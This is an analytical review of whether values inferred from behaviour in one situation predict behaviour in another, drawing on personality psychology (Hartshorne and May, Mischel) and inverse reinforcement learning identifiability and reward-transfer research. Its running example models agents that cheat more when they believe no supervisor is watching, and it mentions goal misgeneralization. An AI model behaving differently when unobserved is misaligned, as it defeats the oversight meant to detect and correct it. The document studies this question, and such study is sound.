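# Do values inferred from behaviour in one situation predict behaviour in another? The evidence from personality psychology and from AI

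## Inferring values from behaviour, and three meanings of consistency

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what an agent wants by watching what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a language model. Engineers use reward inference to build machines that pursue the goals of the people they learn from, and economists use a nearly identical method to predict how people would respond to an untried tax. Both usually aim to draw conclusions about behaviour that nobody has observed yet. Personality psychologists have tested a closely related idea for about a century by checking whether people who behave a certain way in one situation also do so in another.

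If an agent has completed a hundred tasks under supervision without ever cheating, will it cheat when nobody is watching? In a 1928 study, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May asked roughly this question about more than 10,000 schoolchildren. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, places that study at the start of a sixty-year dispute over whether people behave consistently at all.

To predict from the hundred clean tasks what the agent will do once the supervisor leaves, we also have to assume that something stays the same, such as how often the agent cheats, how it ranks against other agents, or what its goals are. One of these can stay the same while the others change, and Krahé thinks the dispute was harder to resolve because its participants did not always make clear which kind of consistency they meant.

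### From choices to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the machine-learning version of reward inference. It models decision making in terms of states, which are the circumstances an agent can be in (supervised or not, ahead of schedule or behind), and actions, such as cheating or working honestly. Each action leads to new states with certain probabilities. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so it describes behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and researchers take those numbers to represent what the agent wants.

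Reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

"Optimal" is a strong word, though. If the observer supposes that the agent always takes the best action, a single slip rules out the agent's true reward function. A more forgiving assumption is Boltzmann-rational choice, under which the agent takes better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

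$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect in the long run if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses well afterwards. $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero, it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability that it picks the best action approaches 1. With only two options, the probabilities depend only on $\beta$ and the difference between the options' values. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and honest work is worth 2.2 more than cheating. Since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9, the agent works honestly about nine times for every time it cheats. If the two are worth the same, it chooses each half the time.

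With this formula an observer can score candidate reward functions. In the Bayesian version, which *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) sets out, the observer gives each candidate a starting plausibility, computes how probable the observed choices would be if that candidate were true, and multiplies the two. Candidates that made the observed choices likely gain weight. (Usually a great many of them fit equally well, which is the main technical worry about the whole method.)

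Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists reach the same formula without assuming that anyone chooses at random. In the economists' models, the agent always picks what is best for it, but its choices look random to an observer who cannot see everything it weighs. In IRL, the agent's own policy is random. These two interpretations give different reasons for confidence about a new situation. If the apparent randomness comes from considerations the observer missed, those considerations may not be distributed the same way there.

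### What a correlation of .3 is worth

Personality psychologists usually measure many people in two situations and compute a correlation coefficient, *r*, rather than estimate reward functions. They express each person's score in each situation as how far it is above or below the group's average, in units of the group's typical spread (the standard deviation). They then multiply each person's two scores together and average the products. The result is between −1 and 1. It is positive if people who score high in one situation tend to score high in the other, negative if they tend to score low in the other, and zero if there is no linear relation.

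The value .3 comes up again and again in this literature, because the psychologist Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that correlations between behaviour in different situations seldom get much above it. It is hard to have a feeling for such a number. One translation asks how often two randomly chosen people keep their order:

$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

*The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (Wuensch, 2015) tabulates this formula, which is due to William Dunlap. At *r* = .3, an agent that cheated more than another in the first task has a 60% chance of also cheating more in the second, compared with 50% by chance. At .4 the figure is 63%, which is also how often the taller of two fathers has the taller son in Karl Pearson's data from 1896. Even at .9 it is only 86%. The formula assumes that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Cheating rates would fit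 that assumption badly if many of them were at or near zero, so the 60% is a rough guide.

David Funder's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* gives a higher figure, converting a correlation of .40 into predictions that are right 70% of the time. The figures differ because Funder's conversion treats both the prediction and the outcome as yes-or-no matters, such as whether a trainee will succeed, with half the cases on each side. Dunlap's formula, which gives 63%, starts from continuous scores. The 63% figure is the appropriate one for ranking two agents.

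### Three things that "values transfer" can mean

The claim that an agent's values transfer from one situation to another may mean that the agent shows a given behaviour to the same degree in both. An agent that cheats in 5% of supervised tasks would then cheat in 5% of unsupervised ones. Krahé calls this absolute consistency, and reports that even defenders of personality traits regard it as a straw man. It is also the only one of the three claims that would let us infer directly from a clean supervised record how the agent will behave in the unsupervised task.

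Relative consistency is the weaker claim that agents keep their rank order across situations. Funder's chapter uses the example of talkativeness. Almost everyone talks more at a party than in the queue at the Department of Motor Vehicles, but whoever talks more than the other guests will probably also talk more than the other people in the queue. Correlations across situations measure relative consistency, which is what psychologists usually mean by cross-situational consistency. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same test to AI agents, counting a behavioural feature as a trait only if it correlates across tasks.

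The remaining claim is that each agent keeps its own pattern of variation. It may behave quite differently in different situations, and its rank may change, as long as the differences are systematic and recur when the situations recur. Krahé calls this coherence.

Invented numbers make it easier to see how far apart these claims are. Here are the percentages of tasks on which three agents cheat:

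| Agent | Supervised | Spot checks | Unsupervised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 90 | 60 |

Every agent's rate moves by 60 points, so absolute consistency is very poor. Anyone who watched A under supervision and expected a rate of 10% elsewhere would be far off. But the agents' rank order stays the same, and the correlation between any two columns is exactly 1.

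Now three other agents:

| Agent | Supervised | Spot checks | Unsupervised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| F | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50 |

D, E and F have the same average, and their order under supervision reverses once supervision ends (the correlation is −1). Judged by rank order, they are as inconsistent as a group can be. But suppose all nine numbers are unchanged a month later. Anyone who had seen an agent in all three situations could then predict its behaviour in each of them perfectly, but having seen it in only one would be a poor guide to the others.

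Researchers testing absolute consistency typically check whether the group's average stays the same, but Krahé warns that this does not support any conclusion about individuals. The group average for D, E and F is 50 in every column, even though the scores of two of the three agents change by 80 points.

Psychologists put numbers on these differences by splitting the variance, as Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, explains. The person effect is how far an agent's own average lies from the grand average. The situation effect is how far a situation's average lies from it. The person-by-situation interaction is whatever remains in a cell after both:

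$$\text{interaction} = x_{ij} - P_i - S_j + M$$

where $x_{ij}$ is agent *i*'s rate in situation *j*, $P_i$ is the agent's average, $S_j$ the situation's average and $M$ the grand average. For A unsupervised, that is 70 − 40 − 80 + 50, or zero. For D unsupervised it is 90 − 50 − 50 + 50, or 40. Squaring each effect and adding up over the nine cells gives the shares:

| Agents | Person | Situation | Interaction |
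|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| D, E, F | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Variance shares depend heavily on which situations the researcher included, so the 90% situation share does not show that it hardly matters which of A, B and C one is dealing with. In three milder situations, A might cheat on 35, 40 and 45% of tasks, B on 45, 50 and 55%, and C on 55, 60 and 65%. The agents would differ from one another exactly as much as before and keep the same order in every situation, but the person share would rise from 10% to 80%. A large situation share is therefore not, by itself, evidence that individuals lose their rank.

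In 22 samples that Lakey reviews, people rated how anxious they would feel in situations such as giving a speech or receiving a summons from the police. The interaction between person and situation accounted for 17% of the variance, persons for 8% and situations for 7%. Other sources accounted for the remaining two thirds or so. An interaction that shows up once may be due to chance, and Funder (2009) objects in *Persons, behaviors and situations* that some of the variation within a person is simply error. Telling a real pattern from chance requires measuring the same agents in the same situations again. This second measurement tests temporal stability, which is whether individuals keep their rank order when the same situation recurs.

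### Why a reward is not a trait

A trait is a lasting tendency on which individuals differ, such as honesty or sociability. Because it describes an agent relative to others, an agent observed alone has no rank on it. A reward function describes what a single agent is trying to achieve and needs no comparison group. The agent's behaviour also depends on the incentives in a situation and the agent's beliefs about them, so the same reward function can produce quite different behaviour if either changes.

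Economists rely on preferences staying the same when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The economists inferred Danish drivers' preferences about cars from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what drivers with the same preferences would do under other tax rates. They expected behaviour to change with the tax rate but assumed that preferences would not.

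Beliefs can affect behaviour as much as taxes can, and differences in belief alone can produce D's three rates of cheating. Suppose an agent gains 2.2 from cheating and loses 11 if caught, with $\beta$ at 1. If it puts the risk of getting caught at 40%, cheating is worth 2.2 − 4.4 = −2.2 compared with honest work, and the Boltzmann formula has it cheating 10% of the time. If it puts the risk at 20%, the gain and expected loss cancel, and it cheats half the time. If it sees no risk, it cheats 90% of the time.

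Suppose D, E and F all have the same reward function. E assumes a 20% risk in every situation, so it always cheats half the time. F believes that the supervisor is asleep and suspects that the unsupervised task is a trap, so it estimates the risk at 0, 20 and 40% in the three situations and cheats 90, 50 and 10% of the time. Differences in belief can therefore account for all the variation among D, E and F. A psychologist who averaged over the three situations would find no difference in honesty between the agents. An IRL researcher who knew their beliefs could recover a single reward function and predict how often each agent cheats in each situation.

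An IRL researcher who did not know D's and F's beliefs would badly misjudge their values. Suppose D's estimates of the risk are correct and the researcher assumes that F shares them. The reward function that then fits F's behaviour perfectly has F losing 2.2 by cheating and gaining 11 by getting caught. The researcher would conclude, implausibly, that F hates cheating and loves being punished.

A similar confusion arises with language models. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text maze with a key and a locked door. They note that a bad move can come from a wrong belief about the maze, a preference for the wrong outcome, or a failure to act on sound beliefs and preferences, and that these causes can look alike from outside. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall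 blocked the way and then walked into it. The values they inferred predicted 45% of the model's moves in held-out data when it reasoned first, and 29% when they forced it to move before reasoning. Random guessing among the four directions would get 25%.

### Four positions

There are four views on what to expect of the agent that never cheated under supervision once the supervisor leaves. Researchers who infer rewards expect its reward function to carry over even where its behaviour changes, because a reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Situationists hold that the immediate situation is the main cause of what anyone does, so the supervisor's absence should matter more than which agent is doing the task. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, reports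 that defenders of broad traits now mostly grant that traits are poor guides to a single moment. They still expect lasting differences between individuals to show in averages over many occasions. *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality* defends the fourth view, that individuals have stable if-then patterns, doing one thing in one kind of situation and something else in another. On that view, a hundred supervised tasks are evidence only of how the agent behaves under supervision.

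## The case that an inferred reward carries over to new tasks

A policy, which lists the action to take in each state, fits the circumstances in which an agent learned it. If a street becomes one-way or a robot's arm gets heavier, the policy may give the wrong action, and it contains nothing that would help anyone correct it. Ng and Russell preferred the reward because it leaves out such details. Someone who knows what a driver wants (speed, comfort, distance from other cars) can work out how to drive on the changed streets and, as The Gradient explains, no longer needs the driver's old policy.

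Economists have a similar reason for working from preferences when they forecast the effect of a new tax. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change whenever government policy changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, conclude from this that predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires knowing the agent's actual reward, not just some reward that reproduces the observed behaviour.

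Many different rewards can reproduce the same behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by describing all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. These always include a constant reward, under which all policies are equally good. Whether an inferred reward carries over to a new task depends on which of these rewards the observer ends up with.

### A corridor with its controls reversed

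Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a room to its right and an empty cupboard to its left. It takes one step per trial, and over many trials it steps into the room 90% of the time.

The agent may value the room 2.2 more than the cupboard, in which case the Boltzmann formula with $\beta$ at 1 predicts that it steps right nine times out of ten. It may instead like pressing the "right" button, by the same 2.2, and not care where it ends up, which leads to the same prediction. However long the observer watches, the agent's behaviour in this corridor cannot favour one explanation over the other.

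Now someone reverses the controls, so that the "right" button moves the agent left. If the room is good, the agent presses "left" 90% of the time and still usually reaches the room. If pressing "right" is good, it goes on pressing "right" and ends up in the cupboard 90% of the time. An observer who picked the wrong reward would predict nearly the opposite of what happens. (Machine-learning researchers speak of goal misgeneralization when a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting.)

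### Goals and habits

Cao and colleagues worked out every reward that fits a given Boltzmann policy. Their agent collects reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and a temperature $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy for such an agent is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The rewards that produce an observed policy $\pi$ are exactly these:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

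$T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. The function $v$ is the reward the agent expects to collect from each state onwards. The observer can choose $v$ freely, and Cao and colleagues prove that each choice gives exactly one reward that yields the observed policy.

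Setting $v$ to zero everywhere leaves the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$. In the corridor, with $\lambda$ at 1, pressing "right" is worth log 0.9, or about −0.1, and pressing "left" is worth log 0.1, or about −2.3. The gap is 2.2 again, so this is "stepping right is good" with a constant subtracted. The bonus for variety exactly cancels the penalties, so every state is worth zero to the agent and it doesn't matter where an action leads. The agent acts out of habit, choosing with the same probabilities in any environment that has the same states and buttons, whatever the buttons do.

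If we instead ignore discounting and set $v$ to 2.2 in the room, 0 in the cupboard and 2.3 in the corridor, the rewards for pressing the buttons are both zero. Everything the agent wants is now in the room, so it has a goal. The habit and the goal come from the same formula and the same behaviour. They differ only in $v$, and the behaviour gives no information about $v$.

With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward function consists of 100 numbers. The policy supplies only 80 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 20 remain free, one for each state. Cao and colleagues also point out that maximum-entropy IRL, a popular family of methods, in effect treats $v$ as constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent does not look ahead. If that is right, such methods tend to recover the habit unless the researcher builds in something to prevent it.

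### Why harmless bonuses stop being harmless

Part of this freedom was familiar from earlier work. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that one can pick any function $\Upsilon$ of the state, called a potential, and add

$$\gamma \Upsilon(s') - \Upsilon(s)$$

to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$ without changing which policies are optimal. This is potential-based shaping. It works because the additions cancel: whatever the agent gains by arriving in a state, it pays back on leaving. Over an endless run they sum to $-\Upsilon$ of the starting state, which nothing the agent does can alter.

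Suppose the corridor is ten cells long and the potential rises by one with each cell nearer the room. Ignoring discounting, the agent gets +1 for each step towards the room and −1 for each step away, so pacing back and forth gives it no net bonus. The bonus may speed up learning, and it also does no harm when the controls are reversed, as long as it still depends on which way the agent moves and not on which control it uses.

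The problem arises when the observer records rewards by state and action, as most of this literature does. Under the normal controls, "+1 for moving towards the room" and "+1 for pressing 'right'" are the same entry in the table. If someone reverses the controls, that entry rewards the agent for every step away from the room, so a bonus that made no difference in the old environment becomes a preference the agent never had. This is why a guarantee of transfer to any environment at all requires knowing the reward up to a constant, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) report in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

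### What it takes to pin a reward down

We could soon tell whether the agent has the goal or the habit by watching it under both settings of the controls. Surprisingly, we could also tell by watching it after a change in its patience. Suppose it starts to value anything one step away half as much as before. If it wants the room, the room's attraction falls from 2.2 to 1.1, and the agent steps right 75% of the time instead of 90%. An agent with the habit would still step right 90% of the time, because it isn't waiting for anything.

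Cao and colleagues' main positive result applies when an observer knows the policies that an agent follows under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. If a single reward fits both policies, the observer can recover that reward up to a constant. Two environments are sufficiently different, roughly, if the actions vary enough in their consequences that any change in $v$ would be noticeable in at least one of them.

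An observer with enough data can check whether an agent has the same reward in two environments, instead of assuming it. With 20 states and 5 actions, the two policies contain 160 independent probabilities, but a reward has only 100 adjustable values, so a single reward would rarely fit both policies by luck. If no reward fits, the agent might want different things in the two environments, or it might not choose in the way the formula requires. The observer could not tell which from this check alone.

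With only one environment to go on, researchers need a further assumption. They can assume that rewards depend only on the state and never on the action, which rules out "stepping right is good". Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this is enough. Alternatively, researchers can adopt a convention for picking one reward from the set. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the reward to carry over is undefined until such a convention is fixed. One common convention makes the rewards in each state average zero across the actions. In the corridor, it gives the room no value and makes "right" worth +1.1 and "left" −1.1, so the inferred reward merely describes the habit. Hao and colleagues also show that the usual two-step procedure, estimating the reward first and then planning with it, carries errors from the old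 environment directly into the new one. Solving both problems together can largely remove this effect, but it doesn't make the convention correct.

### How different is different enough?

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the case where the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations, and their results are less encouraging.

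They describe an agent that can be in either of two states and prefers one of them. Its actions have no effect on where it goes next in one environment and a very slight effect in another, so it acts almost at random in both. A reward with the sign flipped, under which the agent dislikes the state it actually prefers, fits its behaviour exactly in the first environment and almost exactly in the second. Yet the two environments pass the test for being different, since any effect at all is enough. In a third environment, where the agent's actions do control where it goes, a planner using the flipped reward steers away from the state the agent prefers.

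Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle $\theta$ between two sets, each containing the changes to the reward that leave behaviour unaltered in one of the environments. Two lines on a map give the idea. If they cross at right angles, someone standing within a metre of both must be close to the crossing. If they almost coincide, that person could be a long way off. For demonstrators who come within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

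$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the decision problem. At 90 degrees, $\sin^2(\theta/2)$ is 0.5. At 10 degrees it is about 0.0076, which makes the guarantee some 66 times weaker.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that even a reward learned in a single environment works approximately in similar environments, though the possible loss grows as the environments become more different. They tested the two-environment result on a simulated grid in which wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. They inferred a reward from two experts facing winds from different directions, then tried it in a third wind and in a windless grid with scrambled controls (much like the corridor). The reward transferred better when the winds were stronger, which made the experts' environments more different from each other.

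Their guarantees cover the worst case and can be very loose. They also weaken as the agent becomes less random, exponentially so for the standard Boltzmann agent. This is because an agent that never makes mistakes reveals which option it likes best but very little about how strongly it prefers it.

### One reward for every task

Everyday tasks, such as making coffee, driving to work and dealing with colleagues, differ in their purpose and not only in their physics. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) allow for this in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by splitting the reward in two. A known part, $R$, belongs to the task, such as parking the car. An unknown part, $\theta_\star$, belongs to the person and covers things like health, money and not boxing in the neighbours. The person maximises $\theta_\star + R$ in every task.

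An observer who can choose the tasks can find $\theta_\star$ quickly. Amin and colleagues give the person a choice, in every state, between staying put and moving to a reference state worth zero, and they vary the payment for staying. If the person stays for a payment of 0.3 but leaves when offered 0.2, the state is worth between −0.3 and −0.2 to them. Each task halves the range of possible values for every state at once. Starting from a range of −1 to 1, seven tasks are enough to estimate every value to within 0.01.

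Usually an observer can't choose the tasks. For that case, Amin and colleagues count surprises instead of trying to recover $\theta_\star$. A surprise is a task in which the machine acts noticeably worse than the person would have and the person has to demonstrate. If $d$ is the number of unknown values and $\varepsilon$ is the loss the person will tolerate, their algorithm causes at most on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon)$ surprises, even if an adversary picks the tasks. So a machine can generalise well without ever learning the full reward, because the values it hasn't learned matter only in tasks that depend on them. However, the bound doesn't predict when surprises will occur, so the first unsupervised task may well be a surprise for the agent with a hundred clean supervised tasks.

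All of this assumes, as Amin and colleagues state explicitly, that $\theta_\star$ "remains the same across all tasks". No theorem in this literature shows that it does. This is a claim about people, or whatever agent is being observed. Psychologists test it when they measure the same individuals in several situations, and economists test it when they measure preferences in one task and try to predict choices in another. If people's rewards change with context, as defenders of if-then patterns might put it, an observer who pools the tasks will infer a compromise that may not describe the person in any of them.

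### Transfer in recent experiments

In most experiments so far, the researchers write the expert's reward themselves. The experiments therefore test whether an inferred reward carries over to new tasks when the expert is known to have a single reward.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where to watch the expert. They generated sets of ten environments with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and tested the results in 1,000 environments that the methods had never encountered. In some sets the environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, and in others some were near-duplicates and others outliers. These are the worst losses, multiplied by 100:

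| Method | Evenly varied sets | Unevenly varied sets |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a reward, choosing the environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Infer a reward, taking the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infer a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward inferred from one environment did worse than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour, which counts against the claim that rewards transfer better than policies. With several environments, the inferred reward did far better on the evenly varied sets, but on the unevenly varied ones the learner had to choose its environments well to get much benefit. Villin and colleagues also prove that the possible loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, so more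 demonstrations in them do not reduce it.

Their learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that it is indifferent among the squares it can reach. An agent's failure can therefore be informative if the observer knows that success was impossible.

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) addresses a harder problem, in which both the goal and the physical conditions vary. The system learns from experts pursuing various goals under various conditions, and is then tested on a goal and a condition that each appeared in training but never together. It learns one representation for conditions and another for goals, and combines them. On four simulated bodies, it reached 93 to 97% of the expert's return. In a simulation of a robot that feeds people, gives them drinks or scratches an itch, it succeeded 62% of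 the time, compared with 31% for the best competing method.

To get those results, however, the system also received a sample of the states that an expert passed through in the new combination, normally 20% of one run. Gui and colleagues tried smaller samples for HalfCheetah, a simulated running body. Its return was 95% of the expert's with the usual sample, 53% with 10% of the states, 27% with 5%, and 4% with none. They place transfer without any such sample outside the scope of their work. The results are therefore good evidence that adding a little behaviour from the new situation to a lot from old ones helps greatly, but they give little support to the claim that behaviour in old situations is enough.

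Skilful imitation also doesn't show that a method has found the right reward. Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, swapped a more efficient learning algorithm into a well-known IRL method. The new version copied the expert faster and better in the original environment, but its reward transferred very badly, and worse than the old version's. They trace the failure to the new algorithm's bonus for varied behaviour, which became part of the reward and tied it to the original environment.

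### Can anyone separate what an agent wants from how badly it chooses?

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) do not assume this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as having a reward and a planner, which is the process, including any biases, that turns the reward into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

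If we don't know how an agent plans, we cannot infer its reward from its behaviour without further assumptions, because some planner connects any behaviour to any reward. The agent in the corridor may like the room and choose sensibly, or it may hate the room and reliably choose what it likes least. Reversing the controls does not distinguish these cases, since both agents would switch buttons. More environments therefore need not resolve this ambiguity, although they do resolve the one that Cao and colleagues studied.

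Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations would not rule out the perverse agent. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning a sensible planner and reward into their perverse counterparts takes only two minus signs, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, because a realistic account of human biases takes many lines to write down. One such explanation is that the person wants nothing and merely executes a fixed policy. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which no amount of observation can supply. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

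How much this matters depends on what the reward is used for. The perverse agent and the sensible one press the same buttons in every environment, so confusing them doesn't affect predictions of behaviour. Confusing them does harm when a machine takes the reward alone and tries to serve it, for instance by keeping the person out of a room they like. Treating the person as wanting nothing causes problems for prediction too, because it leaves only a fixed policy, like the habit in the corridor, which gives a different forecast once someone reverses the controls.

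In practice researchers do assume a planner, usually a Boltzmann-rational one, and then have to worry about how wrong it can be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think it will never be realistic to remove every error from such models. Most IRL methods, for example, assume that people discount the future by the same proportion at each step, while behavioural research suggests that they discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they find that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

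Villin and colleagues' guarantees still hold when the temperature is wrong or the expert is imperfect, with an added loss proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding because they measure the error in the reward itself, while Villin and colleagues measure how well a planner does with it, and a planner using a badly wrong reward can still choose decent actions in many environments.

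Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) go further in *Human irrationality* and argue that irrationality can make a reward easier to infer. They simulated agents with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, and tried to infer which of 64 possible rewards each agent had. When the observer knew the bias, seven of the eight kinds could make behaviour reveal more about the reward than perfect rationality did. In one of their examples, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not they like speed, so the observer learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who likes speed reveals this by starting to overtake on the wrong side.

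When the observer mistook a biased agent for a merely noisy one, though, its inference could be worse than its initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias worked better than assuming noise, even if the observer got the bias's strength somewhat wrong. This result is encouraging for anyone who has a decent theory of how people go wrong, but it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because Chan and colleagues gave their observer the theory.

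### Predicting values that nobody has shown

Even a perfect method for inferring values from actions would miss most of what people care about, because they never face most of the situations that would reveal it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run from a scorpion in the bedroom, so past behaviour doesn't show an aversion to finding one there, but anybody could predict it.

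On this account, they can do so because people want many things only as means to others, so an observer who knows a person's beliefs and more basic values can calculate the rest. In the paper's main example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she does not want flu. De Font-Reaulx defines the value of an outcome as its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to the chances of other outcomes the person cares about. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Then being vaccinated is worth 0.15 × 10, or 1.5. If she came to believe she was immune, it would be worth nothing.

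An IRL system that observed Miriam getting the injection might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and would predict that she would want it even if she were immune. The corridor example has the same problem, with the "right" button in place of the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx blames the habit of representing people by a single utility function, which can show that Miriam values both the vaccine and her health, but not that she values the vaccine for the sake of her health. The proposed remedy is to model such links explicitly, as a network of causes and effects in the person's own picture of the world.

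The argument gives good reason to think that values are more orderly than they look, and it explains how people can predict reactions to a catastrophe that has never happened. But the observer has to know both the person's beliefs and basic values that hold steady from one situation to the next. The most striking examples also concern values that almost everybody shares. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, but this confidence comes from knowledge of people in general, not from the cousin's past behaviour. Such knowledge would not help anyone guess whether the cousin is more honest, more patient or more afraid of scorpions than other people.

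## The case that behaviour depends mostly on the situation

Situationists think that most good predictions of behaviour work like de Font-Reaulx's prediction about Macron's cousin and the scorpion. They would predict what someone will do from what people generally do in that situation, and would expect the person's record in other situations to add little. Much of their evidence comes from psychologists who looked for stable traits and found hardly any.

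### A vocabulary test and a planted dime

American schools in the 1920s tried to teach children to be honest in the classroom, expecting this to carry over into the rest of their lives. To check whether it did, Hartshorne and May tested 10,865 pupils for deceit, for an average of four hours each, in places ranging from upper-class private schools to an orphanage (Fairchild, 2006).

The researchers needed situations in which a child could cheat without apparent risk but they could still detect it. In one test, pupils picked the meanings of 120 words. The researchers copied the papers, then returned the originals in a later lesson with an answer key so that the pupils could mark their own work. Any improvement over the copy counted as cheating. In another test, children had to solve puzzles with their eyes shut. On one puzzle, an honest child had a 1 in 4,096 chance of succeeding three times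 running, so success was good evidence of peeping. To measure stealing, the researchers gave each child a box of puzzles that also held a dime, and used the seating plan to work out who had kept the dime. Children also had chances to cheat in athletic contests and party games, get forbidden help with homework, and lie about having cheated.

Children who cheated in one kind of test were only slightly more likely than others to cheat in another kind. Later reviewers usually give the average correlation as about .23. At that level, if one child cheats more than another in one kind of test, there is a 57% chance that the same child also cheats more in the other kind. The correlation was much higher when the same kind of test was repeated. In *The Person and the Situation* (1991), the social psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett cite a correlation of .79 between copying from an answer key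 on one test and doing so on a parallel test six months later.

Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit is a unified trait. On their account, whether a child cheats depends on the situation, what the child has learned in similar situations, and whether the child sees what the behaviour implies. May had already said in a 1928 talk that habits "transfer only to situations that have elements in common".

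Some of Hartshorne and May's findings suggest that deception on the same tests depended partly on the child. They reported that deception ran in families to about the same extent as eye colour, and that it varied with intelligence and social background. They also said that they had measured deception in only some types of situation, mostly classroom tests.

A year later, Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. He kept daily records of behaviour such as how much of the time each boy talked at the table or played alone. He expected to find introverts and extraverts, and the results shocked him. Mischel (2004) reports in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that the average correlation between situations was about .14 and that the most common value was zero.

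### What Mischel claimed in 1968

By the 1960s, researchers had accumulated four decades of such results. In *Personality and Assessment*, Mischel (1968) reviewed research on honesty, dependency, aggression, attitudes to authority and other supposed traits, and found little consistency in any of them. He wrote that, with the possible exception of intelligence, "highly generalized behavior consistencies have not been demonstrated". Krahé (1990), in *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*, calls this assessment devastating.

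The figure of .30 also comes from this book, but it originally described something narrower than the later debate suggests. Mischel proposed the name "personality coefficient" for the correlations of .20 to .30 that researchers kept finding when they compared questionnaire scores for a trait with behaviour measured in some other way. Other writers then applied the figure to correlations between behaviour in two situations as well, and treated it as a ceiling. (Nisbett raised the ceiling to .40 in 1980.)

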